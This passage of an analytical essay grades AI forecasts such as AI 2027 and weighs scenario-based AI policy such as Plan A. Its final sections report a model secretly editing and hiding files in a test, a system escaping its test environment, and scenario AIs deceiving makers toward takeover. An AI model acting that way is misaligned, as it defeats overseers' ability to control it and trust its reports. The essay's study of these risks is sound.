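The phrase "during real work" excludes behaviour that researchers provoked in a test, and "the same version" prevents an argument over whether retraining solved the problem. Somebody still has to decide what counts as deliberate, so the writer should also name a judge.

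The writer also needs a probability for the condition. If that is 15%, the chance of the whole step is 0.15 × 0.6, or 9%. If the report appears and the developer stops using the AI within 90 days, that counts against the 60%, though one case can't show that the figure was wrong. If no report appears, the 60% remains untested, even if the AI committed sabotage but hid it too well for anyone to report. The writer therefore needs a separate estimate of how often sabotage would go unnoticed.

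## Scoring a scenario as events come in

Kokotajlo and colleagues said they put concrete predictions in *AI 2027* partly so that people could check years later who had been right. A reader can check by counting how many of a scenario's claims came true, by scoring the probabilities its writers gave them, or by measuring how fast the world is moving compared with the story. These methods can give the same forecast very different marks. If an event happens a year later than predicted, a reader counting correct claims records a miss, while one measuring pace may conclude that the forecast was right but somewhat too fast.

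### Counting hits

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its writers grade in the following edition. Of the 69 predictions they made from 2018 to 2025, 33 (48%) came true, 13 partly did and 23 did not. Counting each partial success as half raises the score to 57%.

Comparing this with a coin flip, which would be right half the time, is fair only if each prediction had an even chance. Getting half right would be excellent for predictions like "this company will buy that one by December", most of which fail, but very bad for predictions like "AI companies will release better models". A better baseline is what somebody with no special insight would have scored on the same claims, for instance by assuming that last year's trend continues.

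A score also depends on which claims are chosen. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five settled forecasts, of which only one was a hit: the forecast that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The site follows the loudest public predictions, such as Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions are often extreme, so a low score for them is weak evidence about quieter forecasters.

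Hit counts make scenarios in particular look worse than they are, because their writers include details they know to be unlikely. If a scenario has 20 details with a 30% chance each, the writer should expect six to come true, so six out of 20 would be exactly right even though it looks like a failure. Readers can allow for this only if the writer has stated the chances. *The Year 2000* got 45 hits out of 100, which was disappointing because Kahn and Wiener had indicated that they expected many more.

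### Scoring probabilities

When a writer does give probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between each probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better:

Brier score = ((p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²) / n

Suppose a writer gives ten claims a 70% chance each, and six come true. The gap is 0.3 for each of those six and 0.7 for each of the other four:

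(6 × 0.3² + 4 × 0.7²) / 10 = (0.54 + 1.96) / 10 = 0.25

Someone who answers 50% to every question also scores 0.25, because every gap is then 0.5. By the Brier score, then, the writer's probabilities were no better than those of someone who knew nothing about the subject. The writer looks better on a hit count, because most of the claims were right, only one fewer than the seven expected at 70%.

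Ten claims are too few to settle much, though. If 70% was the right figure for each claim and the claims were independent, there was still about a 35% chance that six or fewer would come true.

A forecaster can do better by separating likely events from unlikely ones. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the writer chose five subjects, including video games and mathematics. For each, the writer named one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If those figures are right, the expected score is the same for both kinds of task:

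0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

Easy claims can make a score look better than it should. Suppose the writer with ten claims at 70% adds ten more at 99%, such as "OpenAI will release a new model this year", and all the new ones come true. The score falls from 0.25 to 0.125, although the writer has shown no new insight. Comparing the writer with a baseline forecaster on the same list solves this, because the baseline forecaster would also have given the easy claims 99%.

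Correlated claims cause a different problem. If all ten of the original claims depended on whether computing power kept growing, they might all come true or all fail. The writer would score 0.09 in the first case and 0.49 in the second, but either score would be the result of one test instead of ten.

*AI 2027* gives no probability for most of its claims, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it as a whole. In March 2026, traders in Manifold's prediction market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* gave a 70% chance to the leading company having revenue of $45 billion for the year, and 9% to China nationalising AI research. Scoring these probabilities would test the traders rather than the scenario, but they do show which claims would deserve the most credit if they came true. The traders also gave 28% to the release of a model trained with 10²⁷ operations by the end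 of 2025, a deadline that had already passed. Even a claim this precise can be impossible to settle, because AI companies rarely publish how much computing power they use.

### Measuring pace

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the pace of real events with the pace of their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They first checked whether events were roughly following the scenario. Where events were following it, they estimated how fast, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule. They could then adjust their forecasts to match.

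The leading company's valuation is a simple example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the story came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading AI companies reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until October. The rise took about six months instead of two, so it happened at roughly a third of the story's pace.

These are some of the other results:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
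|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Coding time horizon, against a central path from the model | 100% of the pace | 104% |
| Coding time horizon, against the curve the team published | 100% of the pace | 66% |

Both figures for time horizons use the same measurements, but 66% compares them with the published curve, which rose too fast because of a programming error. The 104% figure is the fairer test of what the team believed, though 66% is the right figure for a reader who had been following the published curve.

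Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at about 65% of the story's pace. They got this by averaging within categories, such as computing power and revenue, and then across them. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The difference arises because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. With made-up numbers, suppose those seven run at full pace, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, run at half pace:

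Averaging the predictions: (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 15 = 73%  
Averaging the categories: (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 60%

The team preferred the lower figure because they were much less sure about how capable a given amount of computing power would make an AI than about the amount itself. This is a good reason, and they deserve credit for choosing the less flattering average. But readers would have had more reason to trust the choice if the team had announced it before seeing the results.

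A survey of forecasts for 2025 gives a baseline for these figures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and the group that ran the survey, compared those forecasts with the outcomes. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual figure was 81%, and they expected the leading AI companies' total revenue to be about half what it was. Like the respondents, *AI 2027* was too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, but its revenue forecast was much closer.

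A pace can also produce new dates. In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the pace:

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027  
33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or mid-2029

Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The calculation assumes a constant pace, but in the scenario AI speeds up its own development. If that feedback starts late, events could fall further behind the scenario for a while and then move as fast as it describes. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought it would be hard to know with much confidence, even at the end of 2026, whether the rapid development would begin in 2027.

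A wrong starting point can make progress look slow. The story overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that METR had not yet published, at the time, its study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. By the end of 2025, the team estimated that the speed-up had only reached about the level they had originally assumed for early 2025. If, for example, they had expected it to rise from 1.2 to 1.4 and it actually rose from 1.0 to 1.2, it would have grown as much as they predicted, but a score based on its level would show no progress beyond the story's starting point.

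### The claims that no pace can measure

Lifland and Kokotajlo also went through the story and judged that most of its descriptions of 2025 were on schedule. AI agents that could book a trip or order food did appear, and they struggled to find users. Some of these hits required no prediction. The two wrote that a long passage about how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when they published it and was "an easy one".

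Other claims were harder to settle. The story says that incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die, no longer happen in 2025. That summer, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in the story excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked, but Grok's behaviour was partly provoked and partly its own, so even this careful definition did not settle whether the incident counted.

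One clear miss was the leading company's lead over its rivals, which is three to nine months in the story. The team estimated that the real leader was no more than two months ahead of its closest American rival. This kind of error can't be measured as a pace, because competition between the real companies was structured differently, rather than moving more slowly towards the story's version.

### What the later gradings changed

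In July 2026, after more data arrived, the team raised its provisional estimate of the pace from 65% to about 75%. The AI Futures Project published a fuller regrading on 16 August, which put the pace between 70% and 90%, depending on the choice of measures and averaging method.

Part of this change came from scoring a different set of claims. The team removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including SWE-bench, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. Removing a slow benchmark raises the average, while removing computing power, which was mostly on schedule, lowers it, so the net effect isn't obvious. A record of the scenario's accuracy should keep old milestones, even though they may be of little use for judging the current pace, because forecasters who can drop old claims could end up judging themselves on a favourable selection.

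The team's worst numerical error was in forecasting how much the public would care about AI. Their chosen survey showed no rise. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, because AI did seem to matter more to people than it had a year earlier. They may be right, but forecasters tend to question a measure after it contradicts their forecast. Nobody proposed replacing revenue when it exceeded the scenario's figure.

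The mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", was "more of a miss". In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI research into one project. The team had not heard of this happening and thought they probably would have if it had. It still had not happened by 1 December, when Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, noted that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were competing independently. The chapter's figures were closer. It put China's best models about six months behind America's, against an estimated gap of about seven, and the team still thought its figure of 12% for China's share of computing power seemed reasonable.

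*AI 2027* has its leading company, OpenBrain, earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The prediction was a little easier to meet than it looks because OpenBrain stands for whichever company is ahead. The team could compare it with OpenAI in 2025, and others could compare it with Anthropic in 2026. Predicting that OpenAI would still be ahead would have been riskier.

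Kokotajlo used the pace as one more way to forecast when AI will automate coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had reported that his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than expected. In August, a pace of 75% suggested mid-2027 and a pace of 60% suggested early 2028. Three other methods, which extrapolated time horizons, revenue and the speed-up of programmers, gave similar dates, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because the same people chose the settings for all three models and the pace was based on much of the same data. The team admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

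### Outside graders

Authors who grade themselves know best what they meant, but they have an interest in the result. Outsiders were not always stricter in this case. In autumn 2025, about six months after the story's publication, *Checking in on AI-2027* put the world only about one month behind it. That implies progress at roughly 83% of the story's pace, well above the authors' own estimate of 65% a few months later.

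A reader with no connection to the team has kept a public tracker of 53 predictions from the story. In April 2026 it stood like this:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind schedule | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The result depends heavily on which predictions are counted. Confirmed predictions are 26% of the total. Adding those ahead or on track gives 27 out of 53, or 51%. Leaving out the 22 that are emerging or untestable raises this to 27 out of 31, or 87%. The tracker also has no category for wrong predictions, so one that never comes true can stay "behind schedule" indefinitely.

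*AI 2027 Update* (2026), written by the forecasting group FutureSearch a year after *AI 2027*, found an "unnerving number of parallels" between the story and events. FutureSearch was a partly independent judge, because it had supplied the most cautious of the forecasts published with the story. The reviewer also admitted that it is hard to measure how many of a story's details were right, or how close they were.

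The most striking parallel concerns hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, without training aimed at finding flaws. FutureSearch matched this to a passage about late 2025, in which the training that teaches a model to code also makes it a good hacker. That match puts the real event a few months behind the story. The tracker matched the same event to a more advanced model that the story places in early 2027, which puts it most of a year ahead.

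Another parallel is looser. In the story's May 2027, the leading company sidelines or fires "AI safety sympathizers" as potential whistleblowers. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to cross certain lines in its work for the Pentagon, and a federal judge later blocked the decision. FutureSearch saw the same political logic in both, since each treats a commitment to safety as disloyalty. The theme is similar, but the scenario's much more specific claim, that a company would push out its own cautious staff, did not come true. Only the broader claim that the government would clash with somebody cautious did.

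Because of these parallels, the reviewer moved a forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031. That one-year change seems proportionate to the quality of the parallels. The reviewer also took the lack of news from China as evidence that China would play a smaller part than it does in the story.

### *What 2026 Looks Like*

Kokotajlo's 2021 story has had longer to prove itself. *Introducing AI 2027* called it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years after he wrote it, but that was Scott Alexander's opinion, and he was helping to launch the sequel. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is more systematic. Its writer pulled 35 predictions out of the first three years of the story and graded each one:

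| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The grader also rated each prediction's difficulty, from 1 for something already widely known to 5 for something with no trend to go by. Multiplying correctness by difficulty stops a forecaster from gaining much by stating the obvious. Kokotajlo's average was 3.37, against 2.50 for the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov in an earlier study using the same scale. The comparison favors Kokotajlo because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average. Every prediction the grader marked as plainly wrong had a difficulty of at least 3.

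This grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and the grader changed several marks after showing them to Lifland, who by then worked with Kokotajlo. A second grader might have graded quite a few predictions differently. The share graded fully right fell from 78% in the first year to 50% in the second and 44% in the third. That decline is probably real, though, as one would expect in a story where each year builds on the one before.

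The grader also had an AI model try grading the predictions. On the scale from 0 to 2 for correctness, its marks differed from the human ones by 0.75 on average. Its lack of web access explains some of the gap, but it also confidently graded a prediction about 2030, which was still in the future.

Collier (2026) went through the story with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had foreseen that text predictors would become chatbots, then improve their answers by writing notes to themselves, and that groups of AI agents would follow. In his story, 2026 was the year of the AI assistant. He thought he had been lucky to get so many exact years right. He had also expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and he told Collier that the number was already in the billions.

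He expected new chip factories sooner than they came, and he wrongly predicted agents that learned by playing games such as Diplomacy. His biggest miss was predicting that a flood of AI propaganda would split the internet into separate systems for different political and religious groups. "I think I basically missed this," he said, though he also thought that effective propaganda might be hard for outsiders to detect. Nardo sorted the claims by subject and found that most of the technical ones had held up, but most of the political and cultural ones had not.

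People may remember a successful old forecast only because it succeeded. That matters less here than it does for war games, because very few people in 2021 wrote a story about AI with dates attached, so there aren't many forgotten ones.

### *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay has fewer dated events but makes large claims about where AI is heading. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of these claims in June 2026. Three were on track: the general growth in ability, the growth in computing power and efficiency, and the rise in investment, which was even faster than Aschenbrenner expected. One was wrong. Two were still open, AGI by 2027 and a US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. It was too early to judge the last two, which were about an intelligence explosion and superintelligence.

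Calling a forecast "on track" can be generous. Aschenbrenner expected the computing power used in training to grow about threefold each year. An earlier audit had found individual models as much as a factor of three above or below his line, a full year's growth in either direction. With data that scattered, we can't tell whether a forecast is on time or several months late.

The scorecard marked as wrong the claim that openly available models would fade and that secrets would give American companies a lasting advantage. In mid-2026 the best open Chinese models were only three to six months behind. A reader objected that the claim was not a clear miss, since the most advanced models were still private. The grader conceded part of the point and had already said that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reverse the verdict. Stating such a condition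 beforehand makes it harder for a grader to defend a verdict out of stubbornness.

Verdicts on figures that are still changing also go out of date. In June the scorecard showed AI revenue well behind Aschenbrenner's sketch of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. By July OpenAI and Anthropic had reached that figure together, though neither had done so alone. Whether the claim was right by then depends on whether it referred to a single company.

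The grader pointed out that concrete claims are the easiest to grade, so any scorecard gives them too much weight. The claim about open models matters more to Aschenbrenner's argument than the claims about investment. He wanted the government to lock down AI companies' secrets, which would achieve less if rivals can match a new model within months.

### Who predicted the last 18 months best

A fair judgement of these scenarios compares them with other people's forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared the forecasts of several groups. He found that superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) and the general public were furthest off, and that both had underestimated progress. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders had mostly overestimated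 it, and only slightly.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
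| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster did even worse. He had also given only a 7% chance to AI solving a famous problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by the end of 2027. If OpenAI's solution counts, that forecast's Brier score is 0.93², or 0.86, much worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. One such result doesn't prove that 7% was unreasonable, because events with a 7% chance happen about one time in 14. The stronger evidence against his estimates is that his misses were all underestimates.

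These errors probably shared a cause. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the slower one before it, so when the faster trend continued, he was too low on one test after another. The rows of the table are therefore closer to one lesson than five, and a slowdown would make many of the same people's forecasts too fast at once.

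Forecasters who predicted SWE-bench scores for 2025 were too optimistic, and most people correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment so far. Todd's conclusion that forecasters were too slow applies best to AI's abilities and revenue.

Todd's verdict on company leaders is very different from that of AI Forecast Ledger, which lists as misses Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. Todd suggests that anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. Both verdicts can be right, because a strict hit count treats a prediction that comes true late as a miss. A year's delay matters little to a reader who only wants to know whether AI will become a good programmer, but it may be a serious problem for an investor who borrowed money based on the predicted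 date.

Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts because events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace. That range comes from the team's own regrading, so his judgment is not a separate check on it. His revenue comparison does add evidence. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had passed the combined revenue that superforecasters expected them to reach at the end of the year. *AI 2027* also put revenue too low, even though most readers considered it extreme.

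### What early accuracy says about takeover

Nearly everything that people have graded so far comes before the takeover begins, so a scorecard needs to show how much of the scenario it covers. If a scenario contains 30 claims, and events have tested ten and confirmed eight, "80% accurate" describes only the ten tested claims.

Some of those 20 claims may never get a grade. Many later claims are conditional. For example, if AI automates its own research, China will steal it, or if the systems show signs of deception, the company will press on. When the condition never arises, a fair grader leaves the claim out of the average but keeps it on the list. When the condition arises late, the grade depends on what the writer meant. If the theft in *AI 2027* has to happen in early 2027, a delay makes it a miss. If it only has to happen soon after AI gets close to automating coding, the period for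 judging it has not yet started.

A scenario's early success is still evidence about its later steps, but only if that success was more likely under some views of the future than under others. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% chance that progress is fast and leads to takeover, a 40% chance that it is fast and people stay in control, and a 50% chance that it is slow. The reader thinks the scenario's early chapters had a 60% chance of proving about as accurate as they did if progress is fast, with or without a takeover, and a 10% chance if it is slow.

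| View | Before | Chance of this early record | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, then takeover | 10% | 60% | 17% |
| Fast, people stay in control | 40% | 60% | 69% |
| Slow | 50% | 10% | 14% |

The chance of takeover rises from 10% to 17%, entirely because slow progress now looks less likely. If progress is fast, staying in control is still four times as likely as takeover, as it was before the evidence arrived. A sceptic who doubted takeover mainly because they expected slow progress should raise their estimate a lot, while one who always expected fast progress but trusted people to manage it has little reason to change theirs.

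Evidence about the AI systems' aims would distinguish better between scenarios, but it is harder to grade. A reader commenting under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that we can score a benchmark exactly, but can't check a claim that a model is "aligned" until something goes wrong. The closest thing to an early test comes from Mythos Preview. Researchers told it to try to break out of a restricted environment, and it did, which mainly shows ability. But in a separate test, it found a way to edit files it was not supposed to change, then hid the edits without being told to. That is some evidence for the step in which AI systems have aims that nobody intended, but the story's systems go much further, consistently deceiving their makers to gain power.

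The remaining takeover steps depend heavily on what companies and governments do, which the scenarios have predicted least well so far. The 2021 story was wrong about propaganda and a divided internet, and *AI 2027* was wrong about China in mid-2026. Nardo expects politics, economics and culture to shape AI more from now on, which would make coming events harder to predict than past ones. The mistakes so far don't show whether takeover is more or less likely than the story implies. If China races less, for example, American companies are under less pressure to take risks, but their government may also see less reason to supervise them.

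When Collier asked how much the success of his first story should increase her trust in the second, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He pointed out that *AI 2027* covers fewer years but more changes in technology, including new kinds of AI design and AI research that speeds itself up. The team is unsure about some of these changes. The story goes from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year, but Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that his median for that step was about two years, with a one-in-five chance that it takes ten years or more.

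Lifland also put the chance that AI systems with the wrong goals would kill all humans at under 50%, since keeping people alive might take very little of their resources. In the race ending, the systems do kill everyone. A reader who treats the scenario's good early record as support for that outcome would be more confident in the final step than Lifland, one of its writers, is.

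## Using a scenario in policy and planning

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before events can test the later steps of a takeover scenario. For some purposes, a scenario can help them even if nobody knows how likely it is. An official looking for gaps in a plan needs only a believable story in which the plan could go wrong, but would need a reason to think a particular disaster likely before spending billions to prevent it.

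### Writing a policy out as a story

In the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025), Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo propose scenario scrutiny, which tests an AI policy by trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether anyone in the story is passing up an obvious chance to serve their own interests.

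Turner and Kokotajlo think many proposals for managing AGI fail when someone tries to work them through in a detailed scenario. A person who calls for "democratic, multinational" development may find they have no idea what it would involve. Retraining programmes rely on a bad analogy, because workers displaced by earlier machines could move into new jobs, while AGI could do the new jobs too. Plans to beat China to AGI usually don't cover what happens after the victory. The writer Gwern asked what the United States would do with a one-year lead once China had seen AGI working and started racing to build its own.

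Turner and Kokotajlo's hardest case is a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. They test it in *AI 2027* when OpenBrain is using a system it may not control to do research 50 times as fast, with a Chinese rival two months behind. The company can continue and risk losing control, or stop and lose its lead, and the threat of a lawsuit hardly affects that choice. This counts against the law only as a way to prevent loss of control in such a race. Someone who mainly fears criminals misusing AI would test it in a scenario where the courts still work and the companies can still pay. Turner and Kokotajlo accept this. For a modest policy, they suggest finding a scenario in which it makes a difference, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much the writer had to force events to reach it.

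The best evidence for the method comes from the team's drafting of *AI 2040: Plan A*. They wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI could fully automate coding. They noticed that neither country could check the other's compliance, because much of the technology for checking did not exist. So, earlier in the story, they added a crash programme to develop it, and they changed their minds about which policies matter most today.

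That discovery would be useful even if the rest of the story were very unlikely. A story in which a policy succeeds is much weaker evidence, because its writer decides what everyone does. Turner and Kokotajlo compare such a story to the blueprint a building firm submits with its bid. The client should demand one, but it doesn't earn the firm the contract. They also warn that writing a scenario can make the writer too confident in it, much as vivid detail can make readers too confident.

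One reader objected that some leaders don't follow their country's interests, citing President Trump's tariffs. A footnote to the proposal had already allowed for ignorance and mistakes if the writer explains them. That allowance makes the test more realistic but lets a writer excuse almost any convenient decision.

### How *AI 2040: Plan A* is supposed to work

In the story, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election, and the new president chooses among five plans in 2029. Kokotajlo described the plans in August 2026 on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

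| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as it can |
| C | Slows down by a few months for safety but stays ahead of China |
| B | Slows down a little more and holds China back, by anything from export controls to sabotage or missile strikes |
| A | Makes a deal with China to develop AI slowly and openly |
| S | Makes a deal with China to shut down the development of more advanced AI |

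Under Plan A, companies train new models only in data centres where foreign inspectors make sure that the companies publish their research. Other data centres serve customers in private, and the connections between their chips are too slow for efficient training. Because the research is public, companies in other countries catch up. In the mid-2030s AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and governments hold it there while these AIs help work out how to make superintelligence safe.

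Data centres would keep multiplying under the deal, so if it collapsed, the two countries would resume their race with perhaps 10 or 100 times the computing power. Tom Davidson called this danger "dry tinder". The plan would fit new data centres with switches that let either government destroy them. As a cruder safeguard, America would build its centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

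The danger depends on how much computing power speeds up research. Kokotajlo guessed on the podcast that ten times as much would make research about three times faster, and a tenth as much about three times slower. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, estimates in *Plan A*, a post on further research (Larsen 2026), that a tenth of the computing power would make the intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Kokotajlo's offhand figure of three falls outside that range. Larsen calls this modelling central to judging any policy that limits computing power, so the team's recommendation depends on a number it has not settled.

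The team's predictions about the plan's effects depend on several large assumptions. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander explains that the writers chose to have the United States make only good choices, while other countries follow their interests and cheat when it benefits them. The writers estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. They also expect AI to take over most work. In the story, the government's annual payment to each American rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs.

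Not all of this is essential. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the economic forecasts are too optimistic but that the plan would survive much slower growth. He also says that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan, because it would then impose high costs for no reason. With less growth, though, the deal would have fewer supporters. Alexander argues that the enormous surplus is what would allow a slowdown to satisfy nearly everyone, including people who now want to go faster.

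### Whether too much has to go right

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, at first thought that "too many low probability things have to go right" for the plan to work. He then decided that he had mistaken a hard problem for an unrealistic plan, since this was the best plan anyone had. Another reader, Tyler John, had the same initial objection but did not change his mind, and wanted plans that could adapt more easily.

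Both reactions combine the chance that governments adopt the plan with the chance that it works once they do. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast, report that the team gives something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does happen. According to Lawfare's host, he had recently raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%, after an OpenAI system escaped its test environment in July.

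A small chance of adoption is a poor reason to reject a recommendation. Its value depends mostly on how much difference it would make. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on people. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% without the plan and 15% with it. A campaign that raised the chance of adoption by one percentage point would then reduce the total risk by:

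0.01 × (0.50 − 0.15) = 0.0035

That is about a third of a percentage point, which is a large reduction in risk for a catastrophe of this size. Someone who puts the risk without the plan at 2% could expect the same campaign to reduce it by at most 0.02 percentage points, and might reasonably decide that the restrictions would do more harm than good. The low odds of adoption matter more if working for Plan A takes people away from a weaker policy that is much more likely to be adopted.

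The steps can also work against each other. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the deal attracts China by offering access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that protected America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. Suppose, for illustration, that China has a 60% chance of accepting the generous deal and Washington a 10% chance, and that these figures are reversed for the strict deal. If each country decides independently, each deal has a 6% chance of being accepted by both, even though each country is likely to accept one of the deals. Negotiators might find a better compromise, but the scenario would have to describe it.

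The AI Futures Project expects China to agree because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. This explains China's agreement better than America's. Kokotajlo now regrets that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal. He told Lawfare that strict rules in America would be easier to pass and would make a deal with China more likely. The team published tentative proposals for such rules in August, less than a month after the scenario. Critics had found a weak step and the writers changed their advice, as should happen when a scenario is scrutinised.

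The plan also doesn't have to succeed completely to be useful. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote it, thinks verification and strong transparency would achieve a good deal even if governments carried out the rest badly. Nate Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but he thinks attempting it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

### Judging the plan against its rivals

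The AI Futures Project asks critics to compare Plan A with the best existing plans rather than with a "hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which nobody has to make hard choices. Astral Codex Ten describes Plan A as a minimum standard and says that when a politician proposes something else, voters should ask whether it would lead to a better outcome.

It is fair to ask for Plan D to be compared with its rivals, because a detailed plan has many visible steps that could fail, while "we'll deal with problems as they come up" has none but may need just as much luck. The comparison isn't fair yet, though. Larsen lists several serious rivals that nobody has written out in similar depth, including a long halt, regulation at home first, limits on countries' stocks of AI chips, and a single international project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. The team also judges Plan D largely by the race ending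 of *AI 2027*, which several of the same people wrote. For a fair comparison, supporters of each rival plan would need to write their own scenario and let opponents choose how the other actors respond.

Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, rejected the format as well as the plan. He argued that a scenario fixes its assumptions at the start, and that detail then creates a "false sense of coherence". He thought this one built disputed assumptions on top of one another and left little room for trial and error. He also feared that governments would abuse the powers it gives them.

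In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team answered that coherence is hard to achieve. They had often written up ideas they liked and then found that these contradicted other parts of the plan. They compared Plan A to the plans for the Normandy landings, which were soon out of date but without which the invasion would have been hopeless. They also argued that Plan A allows more trial and error because it gives people ten extra years to experiment.

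Writing the scenario probably removed contradictions, but that doesn't answer Krier, because a consistent story can still rest on false assumptions about the economy or China. Both sides are partly right about trial and error. A reader of the exchange pointed out that compulsory transparency could give policymakers more room to experiment later and still be a very large change at the outset.

### Comparing policies across several futures

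A policy that works in one scenario may fail in another, so a government needs to test it against several. The Government Office for Science scores each of its five AI scenarios from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, how widely companies and countries share access to it, how secure it is, how much people use it, how many jobs it replaces, and how far countries cooperate. After the first set of scenarios, reviewers persuaded the office to treat AI use and job losses as separate uncertainties, because one doesn't always follow from the other.

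The scenarios are most informative where two have the same level of AI capability but differ in something else. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but defenders mostly keep up with AI-assisted hackers in Slow Burn, while attackers outpace them in Open Frontier, where freely available models nearly match the best private ones. Comparing the two would show an official that slower progress does not necessarily mean less danger. AI can do most remote office work in both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but in the first many new jobs appear, while in the second large numbers of workers lose their jobs and most of the profits go abroad. A tax system that relied on wages might cope with the first but not the second.

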